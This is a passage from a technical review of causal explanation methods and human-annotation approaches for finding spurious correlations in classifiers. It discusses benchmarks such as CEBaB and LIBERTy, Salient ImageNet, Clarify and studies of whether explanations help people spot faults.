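Gat and colleagues argue that an explanation method that ignores causal structure can't be reliable in general. Their proof is abstract, but an example with invented numbers shows how it works.

1. A method that ranks concepts by importance should put one above another only if its causal effect on the output is larger. Gat and colleagues call this "order-faithfulness" and consider it a minimum requirement for a faithful explanation.
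2. Take any method that calculates a concept's importance only from the texts, the model's outputs and the recorded values of that concept.
3. Suppose that improving the service raises the output by 0.3 and reducing the noise raises it by 0.2. The method correctly ranks service first.
4. Now imagine a second situation in which an unrecorded factor always accompanies good service and accounts for 0.2 of the 0.3. Improving the service alone would raise the output by only 0.1, but the recorded data look exactly the same.
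5. The method gets the same data, so it still ranks service first. In the second situation this is wrong.

The argument is sound, although the published proof has two reversed signs, which are easily corrected. It proves that a misleading case always exists, but not how often one occurs. Gat and colleagues construct the case by letting the model's output depend directly on the unrecorded factor, whereas a real text classifier receives only the text. They suggest that the factor could act through a change to the text that the explanation method never receives. A causal graph would not help either if the people who drew it left out the same factor.

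Gat and colleagues also prove that methods based on approximate counterfactual texts (texts as they would have been if one concept had been different) are always order-faithful. This result depends heavily on their definition, which requires the errors in such texts to average out to zero. A language model does not meet the definition if it tends to improve the description of the food whenever it is asked to improve the description of the service. Researchers therefore have to test whether real rewrites are good enough.

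### Rewriting and matching

Gat and colleagues tested two ways to approximate the missing text. In the first, a language model rewrites the review, with instructions to change one concept and keep its confounders fixed. The causal graph determines which concepts to name in the instructions.

The alternative is to search existing reviews for a suitable match. They trained a network to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that similar lists indicate good matches. During training, ChatGPT wrote edited versions of each review. The network learnt to place a review closest to its correctly edited versions, then to real reviews that agree on the other concepts, then to versions in which the wrong concept had changed, and furthest from all other reviews. After training, the method no longer needs a language model to write text.

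They scored both approaches on CEBaB with five sentiment models, including two versions of Llama 2. The errors below are averaged over the models, 24 kinds of edit and three distance measures.

| Source of the substitute text | Error with one text | Error with ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT with a few examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Trained matching network | 0.52 | 0.46 |
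| Random review with the right labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random review with the new value of the concept | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting was clearly more accurate than matching. The trained network beat the other matching methods, but using ten random reviews worked almost as well as using its single best match. The network's main advantage is speed. It explained 100 reviews in 0.27 seconds, while ChatGPT took about 245 seconds. The network's error fell to 0.09 when the researchers added the human edits to the pool of candidates, so the lack of close matches in the original pool was a bigger problem than the network's ability to find them.

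The same paper describes a second benchmark with a planted bias. GPT-4 rewrote tweets on subjects such as abortion and climate change to sound like a writer of a particular age, gender or job. The researchers assigned these traits unevenly, so about 66% of the tweets in a farmer's voice came from originals that opposed their subject, compared with 25% of those in a professor's voice. A model trained on the original labels learned the correlation.

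Rewriting again had a lower average error than the matching network (0.39 against 0.59). However, GPT-4 wrote the reference texts and ChatGPT wrote the rewrites being tested, so the two models may have similar writing patterns that make rewriting look better. The errors also measure how accurately a method estimates an effect, not whether it would help anyone notice the bias.

Researchers can also word their instructions to a language model to measure either a direct or a total effect. In one of Gat and colleagues' examples, a patient reports a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste, and the cough can cause the sore throat. To measure the cough's direct effect, they told GPT-4 to weaken the cough and keep the other symptoms fixed. To measure its total effect, they told GPT-4 that the cough might affect the throat. GPT-4 then made the sore throat milder in one rewritten text and left it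 nearly unchanged in another. Both results are plausible, but an accurate estimate of the total effect requires them to occur in the right proportions, a problem Gat and colleagues leave to future work.

### Texts generated from a causal model

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) criticises CEBaB because its reviews are short and simple, its graph has only four concepts with no arrows between them, and a human edit only approximates what would have happened if the concept had been different. It therefore replaces the human editors with a fully specified causal model that generates the texts.

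LIBERTy has three datasets, whose texts average 311 to 351 words. The tasks are to predict from an interview whether a nurse has experienced violence at work, to tell from a medical forum post whether the writer has migraine, sinusitis or influenza, and to rate a job applicant's quality from a personal statement. Each dataset's causal graph has eight or nine variables, including the label.

The designers wrote an equation for every variable. For example, a nurse's department is

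department = 0.5 · gender + 0.4 · race + 0.4 + noise

rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3. One of the published examples is James, an African American man (gender 1, race 0) on a psychiatric ward (department 2). If his noise term was 0.8, the sum is 1.7, which rounds to 2. To generate the counterfactual, the researchers set gender to 0 and keep the noise. The sum falls to 1.2, so the nurse moves to intensive care (department 1). GPT-4o then writes a new interview from the updated values, using the same outline and the same background details about the nurse.

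Because the equations and the text generator are fixed, Toker and colleagues can calculate exactly which text follows from each intervention. But the texts can differ in details that the variables don't specify. For instance, James first trained as a registered nurse, while his female counterpart first trained as a licensed practical nurse. The measured effect of gender therefore includes the model's response to such details.

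Toker and colleagues used the datasets to score eight explanation methods on five models. They trained three of the models further on the generated texts and used GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B without further training. The best method matched texts using a network trained to predict the label. Its average error was 0.34, and it put pairs of effects in the right order 74% of the time. The two versions of matching on predicted concept values had errors of 0.44 and 0.45. Rewriting by a language model, the best method on CEBaB, had an error of 0.55 and got the order right only 49% of the time, about the same as chance.

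Toker and colleagues attribute this reversal to the source of the reference texts. People and language models both make the smallest edit that changes the concept, so their edits agree on CEBaB. This is plausible, but the new benchmark also makes rewriting unusually hard. Gemini, which did the rewriting, had no information indicating that making a nurse female should move her from psychiatry to intensive care. The matching methods could capture such patterns because their candidate texts came from the same equations.

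The prompt may also have mattered slightly. Toker and colleagues told Gemini to keep confounders fixed but let mediators change, and they describe this as the best of four prompts. But in their own comparison on the job applications, telling it to keep everything else fixed gave a lower error (0.54 against 0.57) and a better ordering. The difference is too small to change the overall result.

The winning method's advantage also depends on the model being explained. Its matching network is a fine-tuned DeBERTa, and the method's error was 0.16 when the model being explained was also a fine-tuned DeBERTa. For GPT-4o the error was 0.48, not much better than the 0.52 from matching on concept values. On CEBaB, Gat and colleagues had found that a similar network, trained to predict the star rating, did no better than picking a random review.

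### How much the models responded to each concept

Toker and colleagues also measured how sensitive the models were to each concept. For each edit, they added up the absolute changes in all the output probabilities, then averaged these totals over many edits. The invented restaurant example would score 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.8. The last column below shows the corresponding effect on the true label, according to the designers' equations.

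| Concept changed | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's race | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Nurse's gender | 0.59 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Nurse's age | 0.30 | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Nurse's department | 1.20 | 0.23 | 1.23 |
| Applicant's race | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Applicant's gender | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Applicant's education | 0.68 | 0.44 | 1.36 |
| Applicant's certificates | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

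They conclude that these two language models respond less to changes of concept, particularly to race, gender and age, and suggest that this is likely due to the developers' efforts to reduce bias. The figures support this only weakly. Llama scored between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts in the nurse interviews, so it was no less sensitive to race than to department. Because the score adds up absolute changes, rewording alone can raise it above zero, and may account for most of Llama's scores.

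A nurse's race had a larger effect on GPT-4o's predictions than on the true label. But race affects the department in the designers' equations, and GPT-4o was very sensitive to the department, so it may have responded only to the new department. Among job applicants, GPT-4o's response to race was about two thirds of the effect of race on the true label, while its response to certificates was under 40% of their effect. One would not expect this pattern if its developers had specifically suppressed its response to demographic information.

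The texts may also have lowered some scores. Thirteen annotators checked a sample and found 94% of the intended concept values across the three datasets, but only 85% in the job applications. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o left out socially sensitive details when it wrote the applications, and a model can't respond to details that aren't in the text. Both language models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

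### Graphs that belong to their designers

Toker and colleagues based the nurse graph on an epidemiological study and the other two on looser statistical patterns. They argue that the graphs don't need to be true, because an explanation is faithful if it describes the model correctly, even when the model has learnt something false.

That defence works for the effect of changing a word while everything else stays the same, but less well for total effects. If the designers had left out the arrow from gender to department, the same model would have had a different reference effect for gender, and the ranking of concepts that explanation methods have to reproduce could have changed. In the job applications, the equations code race from 0 (Black) to 3 (Asian), and each step adds 0.4 to the education score before rounding. Nobody measured that number, but it affects which explanation methods score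 best.

The benchmark's designers also don't have to work out the confounders as annotators do, because they put every one in the graph themselves. The benchmark therefore can't test how an explanation method performs when people have forgotten a confounder or drawn an arrow backwards.

### Learning a graph without rewriting

*Explaining Model Behavior with Global Causal Analysis* (Robeer, Bex and colleagues, 2023) applies FCI, the algorithm Sani and colleagues used on bird images and X-rays, to 5,027 Reddit comments and a sentiment classifier's predictions. It uses neither edited texts nor hand-drawn graphs. Software computed nearly all of the 24 features, such as the number of sentences, the number of joyful words and the average pleasantness of the words.

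One graph has an arrow from the number of sentences to the answer "neutral". An auditor might well investigate this, since length seems a poor reason to call a comment neutral. But the graphs contradict each other. The pleasantness of the words affects the output in the graph for the answer "positive", but not in the graph for all four possible answers, where a hidden common cause accounts for the correlation. They can't both be right, because "positive" is one of the four answers.

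Robeer and colleagues report an average stability of 0.988 out of 1 when they repeated the analysis on random 80% samples. That score ignores the direction of arrows and includes agreement about missing links, which are most of the possible links in a sparse graph, so it would not reveal this contradiction. Rewriting some comments with less pleasant words and rerunning the classifier would be a more direct test, but the researchers leave interventions to future work.

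### From an effect to a fault

Researchers can use reference effects to compare the accuracy of explanation methods, but not to determine whether an effect is spurious. All four concepts in CEBaB are reasonable grounds for rating a restaurant, so a method could estimate every effect perfectly without finding a spurious correlation.

CEBaB offers some help with that judgement, because people also rated the edited texts. In the toy example, the lobster review gets four stars with a rude waiter and five with a friendly one. If an edit changes the model's rating much more than people's ratings, the model may be giving the edited concept too much weight. The comparison fails when the raters share the model's bias, as recruiters might if they rated job applications.

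In the causal graph behind LIBERTy's job applications, race affects an applicant's quality only through education and its consequences. Even a model that considered only qualifications would react when the researchers changed an applicant's race, because the education in the text would often change too. An audit of whether a model relies on race itself would therefore have to hold education fixed instead of measuring the total effect of race.

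Comparing the model with the true causal effects would not be enough to identify spurious correlations either. In the medical posts, the disease causes the symptoms, so changing a symptom has no effect on the disease. Treating every feature without a causal effect on the disease as spurious would mean rejecting fever as evidence of influenza.

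## Simpler causal judgements: labelling features instead of drawing graphs

Many projects ask people simpler questions, such as whether a feature is a good reason for the model's answer, instead of asking them to draw a causal graph. Each reply still supplies a small piece of such a graph.

| Question for the annotator | What the answer supplies |
|---|---|
| Is this feature part of the object? | One arrow, present or absent, between a feature and the true label |
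| What else might explain this label? | One hidden node that affects the label |
| What do the model's mistakes have in common? | One arrow from a concept to the model's output |
| Is there a good reason for these two features to occur together? | One link between two concepts, accepted or rejected |

Researchers check annotators' answers in two ways. They can test whether the model relies on the feature an annotator named, for instance by running it on pictures that contain only that feature. They can also retrain the model using the answers and see whether it makes fewer mistakes. Retraining gives weaker evidence that the annotators were right, because it can help even if they named the wrong feature.

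### Labelling the features of a trained network

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked crowd workers about the features a network uses to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. They chose a network trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, because neurons in such networks tend to respond to things people can recognise. For each class, they selected the five neurons in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the network's answer. Workers saw the five photographs that activated a neuron most, along with heat maps and versions in which software had exaggerated the feature. The workers decided whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background.

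Five workers judged each of 1,160 features from 232 classes. A majority labelled 160 of the features spurious, such as fingers for the class "band aid". For three classes, including "space bar", they labelled all five features spurious.

The wording of the question strongly affected workers' answers. Singla and Feizi first defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers then called a dog's limbs spurious, since a dog is still recognisable without them. They finally asked whether the feature is part of the object, which is easier to answer but is no longer a question about causes. *Causal ImageNet* (Singla, 2021), an earlier version of the same paper, called the accepted features "causal", while the published version calls them "core". The new word fits better because a feature can be a reasonable clue to what an object is without being part of it,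 like the keys around a space bar.

Singla and Feizi tested whether standard networks rely on these features by adding visual noise to parts of the photographs. One network recognised drakes (male ducks) with 95.4% accuracy. Noise over any of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise over any of the core features, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Drakes were an extreme case, and averaged over all the classes, noise lowered accuracy about as much in core regions as in spurious ones.

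Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, object that noise tests don't show whether a spurious feature can trigger the answer by itself. A machine learning researcher looked at ten candidate features per class and marked 337 as spurious. After a second person checked these, 322 remained, in 233 classes. The team then searched for real photographs that showed the feature without the object. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled pictures of bird feeders "hummingbird", including some that showed bees on the feeder. A feeder was clearly visible in only 15% of the hummingbird training pictures.

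This is direct evidence that the researcher identified the right feature. However, the team used the network's own feature detector to find the photographs, so the examples show that the error happens but not how often it happens.

### Naming a factor that nobody recorded

In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020) instead ask people to infer a hidden node, a variable missing from the data. In their example, a model learns from the general population that obesity predicts heart disease. It then fails at a rehabilitation centre full of smokers, who are often underweight but have a high risk of heart disease. The data doesn't record smoking, but a person who sees an underweight patient with heart disease might guess that the patient smokes.

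The method has three steps:

1. Annotators see a training example together with its label and write down what else might explain it.
2. Software converts each explanation into a list of numbers, so that similar explanations are close together.
3. Training concentrates on groups of examples with similar features and similar explanations on which the model does badly.

The third step depends on the explanations. Without them, training could concentrate on any group and would select the misclassified examples, many of which may have nothing in common. The method also assumes that the label depends on the features and the hidden factor in the same way everywhere, and that only the mix of cases changes. Annotators can contribute something the model lacks because they know the label. The finished model does not need their explanations to make predictions.

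In the first crowd experiment, the task was to recognise handwritten digits. In the 4,000 training images, 10% of the digits were rotated and 10% were partly hidden, while every test digit was upside down. Workers described in their own words what they thought had happened to each image. Ordinary training reached 43% accuracy, and training with the workers' descriptions reached 48%. Training with the true transformations would have reached 52%. When the researchers shuffled the descriptions among the images, accuracy fell to 42%, so the gain came from what the workers wrote. The descriptions also closely matched the true transformations, which means the workers had identified the hidden factor.

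In the second experiment, the model predicted from police officers' notes whether a stop in New York led to an arrest. Most of the training data came from Manhattan, and all the test data came from Brooklyn. The workers wrote about racism and drug dealing, not about boroughs, but their explanations still raised accuracy from 60.5% to 62%, a bit less than half of the gain from using the true locations. Srivastava and colleagues prove that workers need not name the true factor, provided that similar explanations go with similar values of that factor.

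They also tried to predict the borough of each stop. Accuracy was 61.3% with the officers' notes alone, 64.8% with words from the explanations added, and 65.9% with the arrest outcome added instead. Since the workers had seen the outcome, their explanations may have contained little information about location beyond the outcome itself. The repair worked at least slightly, but there isn't good evidence that anyone had identified the cause of the problem.

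### Answers about the model's behaviour

*CRAYON* (Lee, Payani and Chau) collected yes-or-no answers from 2,875 people to repair a classifier that detects smiles. In its training photographs, most people with black hair smiled and most people with blond hair did not. Participants saw each face with the areas that the classifier did not use faded out, and answered whether they could tell if the person was smiling. The researchers counted the visible area as relevant if all three people who saw a picture said yes, and as irrelevant if at least two said no. They required only two noes because some participants accepted any part of the face, even a forehead. Other participants judged image patches that strongly activated each of 2,048 neurons.

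The researchers removed the neurons judged irrelevant and retrained the classifier to attend to the relevant areas. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of hair colour and expression that the classifier handles worst, rose from 32.60% to 87.48%. The best of three methods that used no human answers reached 37.76%. One of those methods gives extra weight to training examples that the classifier got wrong, but it got only 12 of 20,200 wrong. Answers about 1,000 pictures were almost as useful as answers about all of them (80.64% against 82.27%, both without removing neurons).

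This is strong evidence that the repair works, but weaker evidence that people can find an unknown bias, because the researchers already knew about the hair colour and the participants never had to name it. A participant's "no" means only that the visible area is not enough to judge a smile. The study also reports that yes-or-no answers work as well as detailed outlines of the relevant areas, but software generated both for that comparison.

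In *Clarify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2024) had people describe a classifier's mistakes in words. The 26 participants, all non-experts, looked at images it had classified correctly and incorrectly, then completed the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it". A model that matches text to images then split the training images by how well they fit the phrase, and retraining minimised the error in whichever group had the higher error. Participants spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each of the two datasets. In one, the classifier had to tell waterbirds from landbirds, which usually appeared against matching backgrounds, and in the other it had to recognise blond hair, which correlated with gender.

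| Training | Extra information | Worst group, birds | Worst group, hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 63.4% | 31.1% |
| Balanced classes | None | 48.6% | 65.8% |
| Clarify, average participant | A phrase | 69.8% | 83.7% |
| Clarify, best participant | A phrase | 82.5% | 88.8% |
| Group DRO | A background or gender label for every image | 81.3% | 89.2% |

A good phrase can therefore replace thousands of labels. But these results use the phrase from each participant that gave the highest worst-group accuracy, and picking that phrase requires the group labels that the method is supposed to make unnecessary. For birds, the average participant's phrase also lowered overall accuracy from 96.0% to 84.1%.

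In the hair task, only seven of the 26 winning phrases mention gender. Others include "buns", "smiles" and "white backgrounds". The results varied so little between participants (a standard deviation of 3.1 points) that all 26 phrases must have beaten the 65.8% from balancing the classes. The interface also scored how well each phrase separated the classifier's mistakes from its correct answers. About half of the phrases that scored best on this measure were "men" or another word for gender, so a participant's top-scoring phrase was often not the one that did most to repair the classifier.

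The researchers also used Clarify themselves on ImageNet and found 31 faults. For example, a model recognised sliding doors in buildings but not on cars. Retraining raised average accuracy on the difficult pictures from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points.

### Vetting what software proposes

People can also start from a list of possible spurious correlations. Zhang, Fryer and colleagues (2025), in *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks*, use software to group the phrases in image captions into features and calculate which features tend to occur together. A person then decides which correlations are harmless. The researchers accept teeth with smiles and waves with the ocean, but reject cats with couches. They then change how often training uses each picture, so that couches are equally common with and without cats. This raised worst-group accuracy for recognising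 cats from 84.9% to 90.6%. For televisions, which often appear with chairs, it rose from 72.6% to 84.2%.

The repair targets one named correlation, so these gains are fairly good evidence that the model relied on it. Zhang and colleagues treat the human step as optional and do not evaluate it, so we cannot tell from the gains whether other people would make the same choices.

For each of 240 pictures of indoor scenes, Chai, Qi and colleagues, in *Attribution Analysis-based Concept Alignment*, asked crowd workers to name the concept that had misled a classifier and the one it should have used. In the published example, the classifier mistook an art studio for a museum because of a leather bag, and workers said it should have used a camera instead. An image generator then produced pictures of art studios with cameras. Adding 1,500 generated pictures raised accuracy across 12 types of scene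 from 86.75% to 89.92%.

But most art studios have no camera, so this annotation may have replaced one spurious correlation with another. The generated pictures also made the frequency of everyday objects in the training set closer to their frequency in the validation set, which could raise accuracy even if the model still relied on spurious correlations as much as before. Chai and colleagues suggest that future annotators could provide causal knowledge about the whole task instead of judging single pictures, which would make the method more like asking people to draw a causal graph.

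A list of suspected spurious correlations is hard to interpret until people have vetted it. The software in *Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts* (Dammu and Shah, 2023) flagged 35% to 40% of test images as possible cases. Many were repeats of a few associations, such as racquets with tennis courts, and the researchers left it to future work to find out how many of the flagged cases people would confirm.

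### What a finding costs

*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) extended Singla and Feizi's labels to the other 768 ImageNet classes. Its 137 workers gave about 19,200 answers at $0.10 each and found 468 spurious features. That is about $4.10 per finding, or half an hour of work at the reported wage of $8 an hour. The researcher in Neuhaus and colleagues' study needed about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes, which is less than two and a half minutes per finding, not counting the second check. The comparison is rough because the two projects screened different candidates, but a single expert with well-chosen candidates was evidently much faster per finding than a crowd.

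Labels for spurious features are also less reliable when researchers extend them to more images. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), workers checked whether a neuron's heat maps still highlighted the same thing across 260 images. They confirmed this for 96% of the core features but only 87% of the spurious ones.

Drawing full graphs would take far longer than labelling features. At the 68 seconds per answer that Berenberg and Bagrow measured, one annotator would need 32 minutes to judge all 28 pairs of eight concepts, or about 530 hours for 1,000 classes. Labelling five features per class at the crowd's pace would take about 63 hours.

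### When a single judgement is enough

The simpler methods cannot separate a direct effect from one that passes through a related concept. Suppose 80% of the job applicants in one group have a degree and 40% in another. A model ignores the group and recommends 70% of applicants with a degree and 20% of those without, so it recommends 60% of the first group and 40% of the second. An annotator correctly says that group membership is not a proper reason to recommend someone. An auditor who combines that answer with the 20-point gap will wrongly conclude that the model uses group membership. If the annotator had drawn an arrow from group to degree, the auditor would have known to compare applicants with the same education, among whom the gap is zero.

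The position of a hidden node also matters. In the heart disease example, an annotator might write "takes heart medication" instead of "smokes". Taking medication is correlated with the disease but is an effect of it, and guarding against changes in medication would not prepare the model for a centre where many patients smoke.

The best argument for single judgements is that an auditor of an image classifier can usually avoid these problems by running the model. If the classifier labels a photo of a feeder with no bird "hummingbird", the auditor can interpret the result without a graph. Graphs also introduce errors, since crowds accept too many links and one reversed arrow can make a sound model look faulty. Asking people for fewer arrows reduces the chance of such errors.

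This argument depends on being able to show the model one feature without the others. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their method may miss features such as gender or race, which a heat map can't highlight in one particular place. Changing such a feature also means deciding what else should change with it, as Goyal and colleagues had to do with their pictures of doctors, and that requires the arrows of a causal graph. Judging correlations one at a time can also hide what they have in common. Zhang and colleagues treat cats with couches and cats with keyboards as separate problems, and acknowledge that they study only pairs. Someone who drew "indoors" as a common cause of cats, couches and keyboards would know to check cushions and curtains as well.

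For separate objects in photographs, a single causal judgement followed by a direct test is probably a better use of an annotator's time than drawing a graph. In job applications, medical records and other data where one recorded fact leads to another, leaving out the graph's arrows can reverse the conclusion about whether a feature is spurious. The evidence for treating these two kinds of data differently is indirect, because none of these studies had one group of people draw graphs and another label features for the same model.

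## Whether people find a model's faults with explanations and causal graphs

An explanation can be accurate and still useless if the person reading it doesn't notice the model's fault. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether common explanation methods would help someone who doesn't already know what the fault is. In its example, an engineer receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital tag in the images.

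### Faults that participants had no reason to suspect

Adebayo and colleagues planted a signal (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) in a single class of training images. In one task, they put the tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They then added the signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as faulty if its answer switched to the planted class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class. CHIME had no such check for its planted biases.

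They compared heat maps with two other types of explanation. Concept scores measure how strongly the model's answer depends on a concept that the user illustrates with example pictures. Training-example rankings list the training images that most influenced the answer.

They scored each heat map by how closely it matched an ideal one that highlights only the planted signal, with 1 for a perfect match. These are the score ranges across four heat map methods for the hand X-rays.

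| Planted signal | Main scores | Scores in a separate appendix table |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.62–0.92 |
| Stripes | Described as similar to the tag | 0.59–0.89 |
| Blur | 0.13–0.21 | 0.49–0.92 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps reveal tags and stripes but not blur. The scores in their appendix appear to measure the same quantity but don't support that distinction, so the result for blur is uncertain.

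All these scores are for images that contain the signal, but an engineer who doesn't know about the tag might look only at images without it. On those images, with three of the four methods, the tag-reliant model's maps had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 to the sound model's maps. By the researchers' rule of thumb this is weak, so the maps did differ, but an engineer with only one model has no sound model to compare it with. Heat maps also gave false alarms. When a sound model received X-rays with a tag, its maps still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the ideal map for a faulty model.

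Concept scores exposed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as the parts of the hand that a radiologist examines, the scores did not distinguish faulty models from sound ones. Training-example rankings responded to all three signals, but only when the starting image contained the signal.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, to assess dog breed classifiers. They told some participants, chosen at random, about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

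| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who had not been warned did not clearly reject the faulty models with any of the explanations. Among those who had been warned, only participants who saw concept scores clearly rejected them. But heat maps and concept scores lowered the median rating of faulty models to 3, while people without explanations gave faulty and sound models the same median rating of 4. The explanations may therefore have raised some doubts without leading people to the cause. The published medians combine the three signals, so we can't tell from them whether people noticed a tag more easily than a blur.

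*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without assumptions about what people know about the task, explanations can help them predict a model's answers but not recognise its errors. This is because an explanation computed from a model contains information only about the model. It can show someone that grass affects the answer "cow", but the person has to know that grass doesn't make an animal a cow. The result supports adding human knowledge to explanations, but not necessarily in the form of a causal graph.

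*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting spurious correlations as a significant challenge. It reports that sparse autoencoders, a newer method that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, show promise when the spurious feature is simple but often fail on unfamiliar data.

### Counting false alarms

Whether someone recommends a model is an indirect measure of whether they have found a fault in it. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler et al., 2022), participants called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. The researchers therefore asked participants in the main study which features the model used.

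The researchers invented two kinds of animal made of blocks, which differ in the position of their legs. In the model's training images, colour and block shape also correlated with the kind of animal, while background and posture did not. They randomly assigned 240 people to one of three explanations and analysed the answers of 192. One group saw a plain grid of images sorted by the model's output. Another saw counterfactual images, in which software gradually altered an animal until the output changed. The third saw highlighted regions that represented automatically discovered concepts. Everyone marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the model.

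| Explanation | Found colour | Found shape | Wrongly marked background | Wrongly marked posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted grid | 59% | 93% | 4% | 30% |
| Counterfactual images | 82% | 90% | 21% | 29% |
| Discovered concepts | 32% | 32% | 81% | 68% |

Counterfactual images helped more people find the colour bias, but also led more people to blame the background. Overall accuracy was 84.5% with the counterfactuals and 80.8% with the grid, a difference that was not statistically significant. Counting only the colour answers would have made the counterfactuals look like a clear success.

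The software also changed the background slightly when it altered the animals, and some participants took this as evidence that the background mattered. They were partly right, because changing the background alone reversed the model's answer in 2.6% of cases, compared with 3.9% for shape. However, the background's effect had no consistent direction.

The questionnaire also made the task easier than a real audit by naming colour as a possibility. The bias was still hard to find with simple displays of examples. In a pilot with the same kind of image (*Two4Two*, 2021), 43% of 30 participants found a colour bias and 47% found a rotation bias, while 10% wrongly marked one irrelevant feature and 17% the other.

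### Showing people a causal graph

None of those participants saw a causal graph. Hoque and Mueller (2021), in *Outcome-Explorer*, built a system that displays one and lets users change each variable's value to see how the prediction changes. They compared a simplified version with SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction into contributions from each input. Eighteen people without machine learning expertise used both, in varying order, on data about house prices and diabetes.

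Participants had to reach a target, such as lowering a predicted house price from $35,000 to $25,000, while keeping the number and size of their changes to a minimum. Some changes had no effect. For example, if industrialisation affects the price only through property tax, changing it does nothing once the user has fixed the tax. Participants made an average of 3.0 such changes with the graph and 5.7 with SHAP. They also rated their understanding higher with the graph. The total number of changes, the time taken and trust in the system did not differ significantly.

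This is modest evidence that a graph helps people understand which inputs matter. The interface faded the arrows into any variable that the user had fixed, which made the useless changes easier to spot. But SHAP also gave those variables zero importance, and people changed them anyway. Hoque and Mueller did not plant a fault or ask anyone to look for one. The predictions also came from the causal graph itself, so the display matched the model exactly, whereas a graph of an image classifier only approximates it.

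In *D-BIAS* (2022), people use a causal graph to look for social bias in a dataset. An algorithm infers the graph. The user corrects its arrows, then weakens or deletes those that seem unfair, and the software generates a new dataset from the edited graph. In the researchers' own demonstration on US census data, deleting three arrows reduced the gap between the shares of men and women with high incomes from 19 percentage points to 6. A model trained on the new data was 75% accurate on the original labels, compared with 82% for one trained on the original data without gender.

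Ten people, mostly computer science students, tried D-BIAS and a tool with a similar design that removed bias at the press of a button. The automatic tool was a mock-up, and the researchers set its results equal to the best D-BIAS could achieve. Participants rated D-BIAS higher for trust, accountability and interpretability, but lower for ease of use and mental effort. All ten completed five tasks with D-BIAS, including deciding whether the data were biased with respect to an attribute. The study can't show that the graph helped them find bias, because they had watched a tutorial, could ask a moderator for help, and did not do the same tasks with the other tool.

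The researchers also warn that the graph may mislead its users. In data on criminal defendants, the algorithm drew a false arrow between age and race because the white defendants in the sample were older on average. A prejudiced user can use the graph to increase bias. The researchers widened the income gap to 37 points by strengthening two arrows in the census graph.

Higher trust in a model is a poor sign that people understand its faults. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 people a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. The model was 93.7% accurate, but predicting that everyone passes would have been 94.8% accurate. One group saw eight candidates' profiles, the model's decisions and basic information about who had made the model. A second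 group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those plus charts and profiles of similar candidates.

Participants with the most information agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other groups. They also trusted it more than the group with the least information did, yet that group noticed problems with race or gender most often (12 of 28 people). No participant fully identified the rule. These results mean that the trust ratings in the D-BIAS study could have risen even if participants had found nothing. They don't imply that a good causal graph would mislead people, because Correll and colleagues deliberately left out information that would have exposed the rule.

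### Correcting the graph a network has learnt

Russo and Toni (2023), in *Causal Discovery and Knowledge Injection for Contestable Neural Networks*, go further and let people's corrections change the model. Their network learns to predict every variable in a table from all the others, and it works in the following steps:

1. The software measures how strongly the network uses variable i to predict variable k, by combining the first-layer weights θ between them: w_ik = √(Σ_j θ_ijk²).
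2. It draws an arrow from i to k if w_ik is larger than both w_ki and a chosen threshold.
3. An expert inspects the graph and deletes arrows that make no causal sense.
4. The software sets the corresponding weights to zero and retrains the network, which can then no longer use those direct connections.
5. The expert inspects the new graph, and the process repeats until there are no more objections.

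The experiments had no outside participants. For the census data, Russo and Toni acted as the experts and used common-sense rules, such as that income can't cause age or sex. For artificial data, they simulated an expert by revealing a random 20% of the true arrows. This expert never made a mistake, unlike the crowds who judged causal links in earlier sections. The revealed arrows improved the rest of the graph only when data were scarce, and did not significantly improve predictions.

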